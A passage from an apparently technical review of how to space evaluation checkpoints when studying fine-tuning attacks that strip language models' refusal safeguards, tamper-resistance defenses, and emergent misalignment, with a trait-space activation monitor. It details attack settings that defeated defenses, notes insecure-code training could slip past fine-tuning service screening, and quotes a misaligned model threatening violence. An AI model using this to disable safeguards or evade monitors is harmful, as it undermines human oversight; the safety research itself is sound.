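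Language models can also recover without such help. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its scores on medical exams fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed their starting level. But they tested only every 5 billion tokens, so the scores may have fallen further between tests. The model got steadily better at predicting medical text even while its exam scores fell, so a falling training loss is no substitute for testing the ability itself. This case differs from an attack on refusal because medical training can be expected to improve a model's medical ability.

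The best evidence for recovery without replay comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained small transformers to recall facts about invented people, then fine-tuned them only on facts about new people, testing every two steps. In one version, recall of a group of old facts fell from nearly 100% to 53% at step 30, recovered to about 90% by around step 100 and then to 93%, and later sank to 75%. Testing only every 100 steps would have missed the drop to 53% and made the results look like the start of a slow decline.

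OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, showed a similar sequence. Its recall of known facts began at 87%, rose to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps, fell to 28% at step 80 and stood at 38% at step 400. Removing a single direction from each weight update at step 80 brought recall back to 77%, which shows that most of the knowledge had survived the drop.

Whether the model's recall of old facts recovered depended on the new facts it learned. When it learned random employers and birthplaces for invented people, recall partly recovered. When it learned the manufacturers of real products, recall kept declining, from 73% at step 80 to 55% at step 400. Palit and colleagues think that fine-tuning first shifts all the old facts in one shared direction, toward the new answers, and that this shift reverses once the model has to learn each new fact separately. Product names contain clues to their manufacturers,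 so the shift remains useful in that case and persists.

An attack on refusal looks more like the second case. Its examples all teach the model to comply, so a shared shift toward compliance stays useful throughout training. This is only an analogy, since Palit and colleagues studied facts, not refusals. If it holds, a safety score that falls during such an attack should usually stay low. A temporary recovery is more likely in the capability score, which measures knowledge that the attack suppresses as a side effect.

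The timing of the collapse also depended on the training settings. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, one of the small transformers reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100. A test at step 100 would catch the lowest point in one run and miss it in another, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the learning rate on forgetting. In all five, however, the lowest point came when the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. It may therefore be better to time tests by the attacker's progress than by the step count, although this percentage changed when there were fewer new facts to learn.

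Even testing at every step can miss changes that cancel out in the average. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked individual problems while they trained a small Qwen model on worked mathematics solutions, in the order an earlier training run had produced them. They compared the model's success rate on each problem with its best rate so far. On average, the best rates were 15.6 points above the starting rates, but the model had lost 7.9 of those points by the end, so the average score showed only the net gain of 7.7.

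The same thing could happen to a safety score. If a model complies with 20% of harmful requests at each of two checkpoints, the curve between them is flat. But if the two sets of requests don't overlap, an attacker who keeps both checkpoints can get answers to 40%.

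## Following the attack for three epochs with unevenly spaced checkpoints

Testing after every step is practical for a small image classifier, but a chat model has to write hundreds of answers at each test, and a judge has to score them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests often at the start of a long attack and rarely towards its end. It examines whether defenses that hold up in a short attack also hold up when the attacker keeps training. More training costs the attacker little, and the defender can't respond to it after releasing the weights.

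### Six defenses against one long attack

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and concluded that each one prepares the model for a limited attack. Some train the model to withstand small changes to its weights or internal activations. If θ stands for the weights, such a defense tries to minimize

max L(θ + δ) over all δ in Δ

where L is a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and Δ is a set of small changes. This limits the damage from the worst change in Δ but offers no protection against changes outside it, and enough fine-tuning will eventually produce one. Other defenses rehearse an attack during training, as TAR does, and may fail if the real attack lasts longer than the rehearsal.

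Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen.

| Defense | What it trains the model to do |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Refuse harmful requests while perturbations disturb its internal activations |
| VAA | Stay safe under small weight changes, with extra attention to the examples it handles worst |
| SAM-unlearning | Unlearn harmful answers so that small weight changes don't bring them back |
| Booster | Gain little from one simulated step of harmful training |
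| CTRAP | Break down on ordinary conversation after one simulated step of harmful training |
| SDD | Answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attack damages its general ability |

They applied each defense to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. They then attacked the defended models and the four undefended originals by fine-tuning them with LoRA on 9,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. At eight examples per step, one epoch takes 1,125 steps and three take 3,375. They repeated every attack at three peak learning rates, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models.

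At each of 21 checkpoints, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests from outside the attack data, and a StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. Testing one run after every step would have required about 3.4 million answers, nearly twice as many as testing all 84 runs at 21 checkpoints each.

The capability score was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests totaling 600 questions. Zloczower and colleagues took the most probable letter as the model's answer, so a model could not lose points for badly formatted answers, as TAR probably did in TamperTest. The standard error is at most 1.6 points for harmfulness and about 2 points for capability, not counting variation between training runs.

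### Harmfulness rose in every defended run

All 72 defended models were more harmful after the last step than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 to 0.501 |
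| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP was meant to make the model useless under attack, but the model kept most of its capability.

For VAA on Qwen3, the drop in harmfulness from 0.363 to 0.241 is too large to be explained by which requests happened to be in the test. But capability ended at roughly the level of random guessing, so the model had probably become worse at writing useful answers of any kind, including harmful ones. Testing only before and after the attack would have missed the peak. The measured peak may be slightly too high because it is the highest of 21 noisy scores, or too low if harmfulness was higher between two tests.

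VAA on Zephyr was the clearest success. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates.

A rise in all 72 runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rise of 0.022 counts as much as one of 0.520. Each run used one seed, and Fraser and colleagues found gaps of up to 9 points between seeds, so some of the smallest rises might disappear with a different seed. The average rise of 0.372 is far too large for seed differences to explain.

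The curves also suggest that longer training is not the main reason these defenses fail. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so a one-epoch attack would have exposed most of the failures. The original evaluations may have missed them for other reasons, such as weaker attack settings.

### What the reference run adds

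The step-zero baseline shows how far an attack moved the defended model. A reference run applies the same attack to the model without the defense, which shows how far the model would have moved otherwise.

With Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. The defenses were therefore making almost no difference by the end of the attack. Without the undefended model's score for comparison, the defended models' scores could be mistaken for partial protection, since the scale runs to 1.

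A reference run also shows whether the attack works. If an undefended model stayed safe under the same training, a flat curve for the defended model would not be evidence that it resists the attack. A control run instead tests whether the harmful content of the examples matters.

As with TAR, comparison with the undefended model at release shows how much capability the defense itself removed. Zephyr scored 0.664 without a defense and 0.425 with VAA, a loss of 24 points before the attack began. The attack then lowered the score by about 5 more points, which is close to the noise.

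Comparing the two curves gives an estimate of how long the defense delayed the attack. Suppose an undefended model's harmfulness passes 0.3 between the tests at steps 33 and 48, and a defended model's passes it between steps 104 and 153. The defended model then took between 2.2 (104/48) and 4.6 (153/33) times as many steps to reach that level. The range is wide because each model could have passed 0.3 at any point between its two tests.

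Reference runs add relatively little work, because every defense on the same model can share them. Here, 12 reference runs served 72 defended ones.

### Logarithmic and equal spacing

Zloczower and colleagues ran 21 tests during the attack. Six fell in the first 10 steps, at steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The next nine came at steps 15, 22, 33, 48, 70, 104, 153, 225 and 331, and the last six at steps 488, 718, 1,057, 1,557, 2,292 and 3,375. The spacing is roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step number is roughly a fixed multiple of the one before, so only four tests came after step 1,000.

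If 21 points were spaced logarithmically from 1 to 3,375, each would be about 1.50 times the one before (the twentieth root of 3,375), and the last gap would be about 1,125 steps, or one epoch. The actual list grows by a factor of about 1.47 after the first few entries, and its last gap is 1,083 steps. Rounding 22 logarithmically spaced points to whole steps gives exactly this list, which has 21 entries because the first two points both round to 1.

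If the same number of tests were equally spaced, they would fall at step 0 and then about every 169 steps. The table compares the two schedules on four hypothetical changes.

| Change in safety | Logarithmic spacing | Equal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 20, recovers by step 60 | Three tests fall within the drop | No test between steps 0 and 169 |
| Fails for good at step 40 | Failure between steps 33 and 48 | Failure between steps 0 and 169 |
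| Falls at step 1,600, recovers by step 2,200 | No test between steps 1,557 and 2,292 | Four tests fall within the drop |
| Fails for good at step 2,500 | Failure between steps 2,292 and 3,375 | Failure between steps 2,363 and 2,531 |

The logarithmic gaps are shorter than 169 steps up to step 488 and longer after that. Logarithmic spacing locates a lasting failure to within a factor of about 1.5, while equal spacing locates it to within 169 steps. Relative precision is usually more useful for judging a defense, because a 40-step difference is large between safeguards that last 40 and 80 steps but negligible between ones that last 3,000 and 3,040.

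Of the 21 tests, 18 fall in the first epoch, one in the second and two in the third. This spacing is a drawback for a study of continued training, because only three scores show the shape of the curve over the last two epochs. It doesn't affect the comparison between release and the last step.

The attack used the same shuffled order of examples in every epoch, and Yang and colleagues found that a fixed order can make a model's loss rise and fall once per epoch. If harmfulness followed such a cycle, these tests would show very little of it, because steps 1,057, 2,292 and 3,375 all lie within 68 steps of the end of an epoch and step 1,557 is the only late test near the middle of one.

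Uneven spacing also affects any average over the attack, such as the TRI. Fifteen of the 21 scores come from the first tenth of training, so a plain average would give that tenth 71% of the weight. An average over steps has to weight each interval by its length. The last interval then gets 32% of the total weight, although it is based on only two tests.

### Why a checkpoint is not a shorter attack

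A curve of this kind tempts readers to treat the score at step 104 as the result of a 104-step attack. The learning rate makes that wrong. After the warmup, it followed a cosine curve:

rate(t) = ½ × peak × (1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the number of steps since the warmup and T is the number of steps from there to the end of the run. Because T is in the formula, the rate at any step depends on how long the attacker planned to train. The *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about halfway checkpoints, which come from a rate chosen for a decay that hasn't happened yet.

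The warmup matters even more for the early tests. It took 337 steps, a tenth of the run, so 15 of the 21 checkpoints come before the learning rate reached its peak. A separate 104-step attack with the same proportions would finish its warmup at about step 10 and lower the rate to zero by the end.

The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how far training can move the weights. The next table gives this sum as a multiple of the peak rate. For the separate attacks, it is about half the number of steps, because the rate averages half its peak during both warmup and decay.

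| Step | Learning rate, as a share of the peak | Sum so far in the 3,375-step run | Sum for a separate attack of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9% | 1.6 | 17 |
| 104 | 31% | 16 | 52 |
| 331 | 98% | 162 | 166 |
| 1,057 | 87% | 856 | 529 |

A separate 33-step attack would therefore train about ten times as hard as the first 33 steps of the long run. A safeguard that survives to step 33 on the curve might not survive an attack planned for 33 steps. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their early checkpoints don't show the least training an attacker would need. A shorter warmup won't always help the attacker, though, since Qi and colleagues had to lengthen the warmup to break TAR reliably.

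At step 1,057 the long run has trained harder than the separate attack, but its learning rate is still near the peak. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) trained language models from scratch and compared intermediate checkpoints from one long run with shorter runs, each with a cosine schedule tuned for its length. The checkpoints had substantially higher loss. A fine-tuning attack may behave differently, but if the same holds, the curve will tend to understate what a well-planned shorter attack can do.

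Training a separate attack for each of the 21 lengths would remove the problem, but it would take 10,516 steps, about three times as many as the single run. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer steps, used for a family of models trained from scratch. The developers kept the learning rate constant after the warmup. Whenever they needed a finished model, they copied the current one and lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy, while the main run continued unchanged.

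In an attack, each copy could branch off at 90% of its intended length and decay the learning rate over the last 10%, the proportions that Meterez and colleagues used. Training all 21 lengths would then take about 4,090 steps, only 21% more than the original run. The shared warmup would have to be short, or the earliest copies would still branch off before the learning rate peaked.

### The first checkpoint as the baseline

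The warmup starts from a learning rate of zero, so the first step processes eight examples without changing the weights. The model at step 1 is therefore identical to the released model, and its scores are the step-zero baseline. Zloczower and colleagues plotted this baseline at the number of tokens in those eight examples, which also allows it to appear on a logarithmic axis, where zero cannot be shown.

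This works only with such a warmup. If someone reused the list of checkpoints with a constant learning rate, the first test would come after a full-strength update and the run would have no baseline. Testing the released model directly is safer.

The next few checkpoints are nearly baselines too. The learning rates up to step 10 add up to only 0.13 of the peak rate, and those up to step 22 add up to 0.69. Eight of the 21 tests therefore measure models that have had the equivalent of less than one training step at the peak rate. These tests could serve as a check on noise, since large differences between their results would suggest it. But the curve would have been more informative if some of them had been moved to the second and third epochs.

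### Steps, examples and tokens

The horizontal axis can count training steps, examples or tokens, and the choice affects how attacks compare. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks, including one by Łucki and colleagues that ran for up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, and one by Qi and colleagues that ran for up to 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step. At those limits, the second attack takes a third as many steps but processes about 21 times as many examples.

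Even the number of examples is ambiguous, because an attacker can reuse them. After s steps, the attack by Zloczower and colleagues had processed 8s examples, but at most 9,000 different ones. After step 1,125, every example was a repeat. If a curve levels off in the second epoch, the model may have learned all it can from those 9,000 examples, and new ones might change it further.

Zloczower and colleagues plotted tokens, counting only those in the harmful answers and including repeats. Unlike steps, token counts reflect the length of the examples. But Llama 2 and Qwen3 split text into tokens differently, so the same 9,000 examples give different totals. Token counts are therefore good for comparing a defended model with its own reference run, but less good for comparing model families.

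Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, expressed a defense's strength as a single number, measured in tokens. They trained small models from scratch on text without medical documents, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They also interrupted training at regular intervals to raise the model's loss on medical text. They then attacked the trained models by fine-tuning them on medical papers, and measured the loss on other medical papers after every step. The attack's target was the loss of a reference model trained on unfiltered text.

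For models with about a billion parameters, the attack took 0.10 million tokens to succeed when only the documents had been removed, and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, when the interruptions were added. At 40,960 tokens per step, that is about 2.5 steps and 51 steps. With tests every 100 steps, the attack would already have succeeded on both models by the first test after the baseline.

The ratio of 20 is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is small. If the weaker model had taken 2 or 3 steps instead of 2.5, the ratio would have been 26 or 17. Glarou and Jaggi could test at every step because measuring a loss doesn't require the model to generate answers. They also chose the attacker's learning rate separately for each model to reach the threshold as fast as possible, which largely avoids mistaking a slow schedule for a strong defense.

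### Ten thousand steps against filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer attack. They removed documents on hazardous biology from the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then fine-tuned them on the biology texts that accompany WMDP. The attack lasted two epochs, or about 10,000 steps of 16 examples each and 305 million tokens in total. These models still resisted the attack at the end, while earlier defenses had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

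The plot shows the average of four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. An attacker would use whichever method worked better, so plotting the two separately would have been more informative.

These results seem to contradict those of Glarou and Jaggi, whose filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens, about a three-thousandth as many as here. The models and subjects differ, but the main reason is probably the choice of test. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas answering questions about viruses requires facts. The amount of training needed to undo filtering therefore depends on what the attacker has to recover.

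Multiple-choice questions have a weakness in a long attack, because the model may get better at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 WMDP biology questions that three other models answered correctly from the four options alone. Before any attack, one filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set but 34.7% without those questions, so its baseline partly measured guesswork. To test whether unfamiliarity with the format was lowering a filtered model's score, they also fine-tuned it on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents without hazardous biology, and its score rose by only 2 points.

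O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large attack. Theirs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, the number of different examples is a better measure of the attacker's costs than the number of steps.

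### When longer training brings recovery

Longer training doesn't always make a model less safe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned models on harmless instructions reworded to sound suspicious, so that the models tended to refuse them, and paired each with its original helpful answer. Learning to answer these requests also made the models answer harmful ones.

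Their main test came at step 300, which is just over one epoch with 1,000 examples and four per step. They then extended some runs to step 1,000, or four epochs. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.56 for harmfulness at step 300 and 2.47 at step 1,000, so the effect persisted. A control run on the original instructions scored 1.04 at both points.

In another version of the data, Wang and colleagues left the instructions unchanged and added alarming keywords at the end. Compliance with harmful requests rose early in training but had largely fallen back by step 300. They consider this consistent with a shortcut in which the model can learn to discount keywords that always appear in the same place, without changing its refusal behavior more generally. When the keywords were scattered through the instruction, that shortcut wasn't available, and compliance fell back only partly.

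A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B tested the two placements only at step 300. The model answered 5% of harmful requests without a refusal when four keywords were at the end of the instruction, and 69% when the same four were scattered through it. If this larger model's rate also rose early in training, the 5% understates what an attacker could have obtained by stopping sooner.

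## Emergent misalignment: finding when it starts with closely spaced checkpoints

Most of the attacks described so far trained a model on the kind of behavior that the tests measured. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code.

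In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein asked two fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

An attacker could cause emergent misalignment on purpose by fine-tuning a model on insecure code, which would probably look less suspicious to a fine-tuning service than harmful instructions. A developer could also cause it by accident by training on unchecked code. In either case, a refusal test may miss the damage. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, down from 99.0%, while its score on a broader alignment test fell from 91.8% to 77.0%.

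### Malicious behavior within 16 steps

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a model after every second training step to find out when different kinds of bad behavior begin. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 9,986 medical examples or 7,444 math examples. Each dataset had normal, mildly bad and strongly bad versions, for a total of six runs. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts), for "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate people) and for coherence.

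On the bad medical data, hallucination began rising at step 2, and evil at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the evil score was 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. It stayed near zero on normal data, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the rise.

Testing every 100 steps would have missed almost all of this. The first test after the baseline would have shown that both scores had risen, but not which rose first. It would also have come after both peaks. Park and colleagues place the hallucination peak between checkpoints 10 and 30 and the evil peak between checkpoints 15 and 40. Checkpoints were two steps apart, so both peaks came by step 80.

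In the math runs, hallucination rose above 60, but the evil score never reached 0.75 out of 100. Park and colleagues still report an onset for the evil score, at steps 160 to 186. A score that low could easily be noise from the judge, so this onset means little. The medical onset is much more reliable, because the score climbed so fast that setting the threshold at 5 or at 30 would move the onset by only a few steps.

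### How much warning hallucination gave

*Emergent Misalignment* reports in its abstract that hallucination appears about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behavior, and the slides present this gap as time in which a developer could intervene. At two steps per checkpoint, the gap is 36 to 44 steps. But if malicious behavior began by step 16, only eight checkpoints had been saved by then, so hallucination could not have appeared 18 checkpoints earlier.

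The reported onsets give a much shorter lead. With tests every h steps, a change that first shows up at step t happened after step t − h and no later than step t. If one change first shows up at step t₁ and another at step t₂, the true lead lies within

(t₂ − t₁) ± h

Here t₁ is 2, t₂ is 14 to 16 and h is 2, so hallucination led by 10 to 16 steps, or five to eight checkpoints. If tests had run every 100 steps and both changes had first shown up at step 100, the lead would have been 0 ± 100 steps, and either could have come first.

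The claimed figure might be the distance between the two peaks in some runs. That gap would give little warning, because the evil score was already 31 to 47 by checkpoint 10.

Hallucination is also not specific to emergent misalignment. In the math runs it rose, but no malicious behavior followed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise reports that hallucination increases with any fine-tuning, benign or malicious, so OpenAI's researchers subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code.

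### What a control run adds

Schreiber and Goldstein built their whole study on that subtraction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They also trained each model on secure code with the same settings, as a control run. Their alignment test has 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is

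difference = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

A positive difference means the insecure code did more harm than ordinary fine-tuning does. The results for GPT-4o, here in percent, show how much the comparison matters.

| Test | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Loss since release | Loss relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
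| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 | 12.0 | 19.5 |

Training on secure code, the control, changed scores little on the first two tests but raised the TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points. Comparing only with the step-zero baseline would therefore understate the effect of the insecure code on TruthfulQA by more than a third.

Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), but starting alignment didn't predict the difference between the insecure runs and the secure control runs (−0.15, not significant). Well-aligned models may therefore lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, rather than being especially vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

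Secure code differs from insecure code in both quality and apparent intent, so a secure-code control alone can't separate their effects. Betley and colleagues therefore used a second control, in which users requested insecure code for teaching. Training on this data didn't cause broad misalignment, so insecure code alone wasn't enough. The model apparently had to learn to give insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

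Subtracting the control run's effect fails when the control run itself greatly reduces safety. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes fine-tuning attacks with no harmful data. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B that had lost their refusal behavior and then become safer through training against detectors of harmful content in their activations. Fine-tuning one of them for 75 steps on 400 harmless conversations raised its StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.83, averaged over three seeds. The score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12.

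When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the two models scored 0.66 and 0.86. Subtracting the control's score gives −0.17 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. The first model's safeguard failed under any fine-tuning, so its negative difference doesn't mean that harmful data made it safer. Researchers should therefore publish the control's score alongside the scores from before and after the attack.

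### The last safe checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, which takes 43 steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the skill of writing insecure code the model had learned. They then looked for the latest checkpoint whose alignment score didn't differ significantly from the control's. The table lists the seven open-model runs that ended in emergent misalignment.

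| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Examples seen | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

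On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by their last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned the task, and that stopping early avoids it.

The paper reports saving eight checkpoints, one every five steps. That can't be right for these runs, because every safe step in the table is a multiple of four and none is a multiple of five. The other steps in the paper are also multiples of four, except for a few within the first three steps and one at step 31. The real interval was almost certainly four steps. If so, misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 became detectable between steps 8 and 12, or after 1,024 to 1,536 examples.

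The search rule is a bigger problem. Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of the run and stopped at the first checkpoint that passed. Suppose a model is significantly misaligned from step 12 to step 28, happens to pass at step 32, and fails again at steps 36 and 40. The rule gives 32 as the last safe step. This error can only make misalignment seem to start later than it did, so the 93% may be too high. Working forwards and stopping at the last checkpoint before the first failure would be safer, although a false alarm could then make the estimated start too early.

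GPT-4o isn't in the table because OpenAI's service returned only the final model. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to create checkpoints by splitting the dataset and fine-tuning on each part in turn, but small parts produced no measurable change and large ones went past the transition in one step. They instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The lower learning rate may help a developer who can't see checkpoints, but it doesn't show when the misalignment started.

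### Why "no significant difference yet" depends on sample size

A checkpoint may show no significant difference from the control because the model is fine or because the test uses too few completions to detect the harm. In a hypothetical run, the true difference from the control grows by 0.05 points per step, reaching 2 points at step 40. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 4, and tests are run every four steps. Ignoring sampling noise in the measured scores, the step at which harm is first detected depends only on the number of completions.

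| Completions per model | Smallest significant difference | Last "safe" step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 20 |
| 720 | 0.41 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, but the smallest test would suggest that misalignment emerges halfway through training, while the largest would show that it begins as soon as training starts.

Something similar may have happened with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has the latest safe step in the study. Its final difference was 2.29 points, with a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. At that precision, a difference of up to about 1.7 points would not be significant, so the model could have had three quarters of its final damage at step 36 and still counted as safe. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the published figures imply that a difference of 0.4 points would have been significant.

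With scores between 0 and 10, a standard error of 0.9 is possible only if at least one of the two models had fewer than about 70 scored completions instead of 720. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that consisted of code, which probably explains the shortfall. On TruthfulQA, the last safe checkpoint in the same run came much earlier, at step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. Truthfulness may really have failed first, but the weak alignment test could account for much of the gap.

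In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that had learned the task better than another and was also better aligned. The largest such advantage kept shrinking as they evaluated more answers, so much of it was probably noise.

A better rule is to decide in advance how much harm is acceptable, say 0.5 points, and call a checkpoint safe only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that limit. A small test then makes it harder to declare a model safe. With 100 completions in the example, the interval extends 1.11 points above the measured difference, so not even the released model would normally pass. With 720 completions, it extends 0.41 points, so the released model would pass, while step 4, where the true difference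 is 0.2, would usually fail.

### Early in one study, late in the other

Park and colleagues say that misalignment emerges extremely early, while Schreiber and Goldstein say that it emerges late. The disagreement is hard to judge from step numbers, since step 16 in the first study is later than step 8 in the second. It helps to count training examples instead. Park and colleagues probably used batches of 16, because one pass through nine tenths of each dataset would then give exactly the 210 to 281 checkpoints in their runs, with the longer runs on the medical data.

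Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned their twelve open models on reckless medical advice, and those runs make the best comparison. The table is based on the assumption that the medical runs used the same batch size and number of steps as the runs on code.

| Experiment | What the date marks | Steps | Examples seen | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, medical | First rise in evil score | 14–16 | 224–256 | 2.5–2.8% |
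| Schreiber and Goldstein, medical | Last safe checkpoint | 1–4 | 128–512 | 2–9% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code | Last safe checkpoint | 8–36 | 1,024–4,608 | 19–84% |

On medical data the two studies agree fairly well. Eleven of the twelve models had their last safe checkpoint within the first four steps, and the twelfth had none. Misalignment also came early relative to learning, when the training loss had completed on average only 39% of its eventual fall. Stopping early could not have kept 90% of the progress in any of these runs. The finding that misalignment starts late therefore applies only to insecure code, and only to the minority of runs in which insecure code caused misalignment.

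The likely reason is that bad medical advice, which involves harming people, is closer to the alignment test questions than insecure code is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of closeness in the original model's internal representations. Test prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Testing with medical prompts would therefore tend to show an earlier onset than testing with prompts about wishes or dinner parties, even on the same checkpoints.

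The models also differed. Park and colleagues used one model with 7 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein, when training on insecure code, found misalignment with both seeds only in models above 200 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein also used larger batches, so they made four weight updates over the same number of examples for which Park and colleagues made 32. Park and colleagues date the start of misalignment to the first visible rise in a score, while Schreiber and Goldstein date it to the first significant difference from a control, which will usually come later.

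Even with the data and model fixed, the measured start of misalignment depends on the prompts used to test the model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested an early-stopped Qwen3-235B that had looked safe under ordinary prompts, adding system prompts that told it to be malicious or evil or to write insecure code. It gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and far above the control's 21% to 27%. So misalignment had already begun at the "safe" checkpoint, but the ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better. Under the "evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

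Some independent evidence suggests that models learn the task before they become broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the rate of insecure code rose above its starting level slightly before the broader measures did. However, Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment mostly grew as the training loss fell, and no learning-rate schedule they tried clearly separated the two. With other data, there may be no safe gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned for a developer to rely on.

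### An internal signal between behavioral tests

Frequent behavioral tests take a lot of computation, so *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations instead. It tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers ran the released model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to show its opposite. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the direction for that trait.

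At each checkpoint, the model then reads 115 neutral prompts without answering them. If h(k) is its average activation at checkpoint k and d is the direction for a trait, the change in that trait is

change = h(k) · d − h(0) · d

The seven changes go into a statistical model that predicts the share of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it on earlier fine-tuning runs for which they had behavioral scores, and set it to raise an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

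The monitor was tested on 36 new LoRA runs, which covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets. Each run saved a checkpoint every ten steps, for a total of 468. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (4 of 217) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones (5 of 251). All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous. A monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

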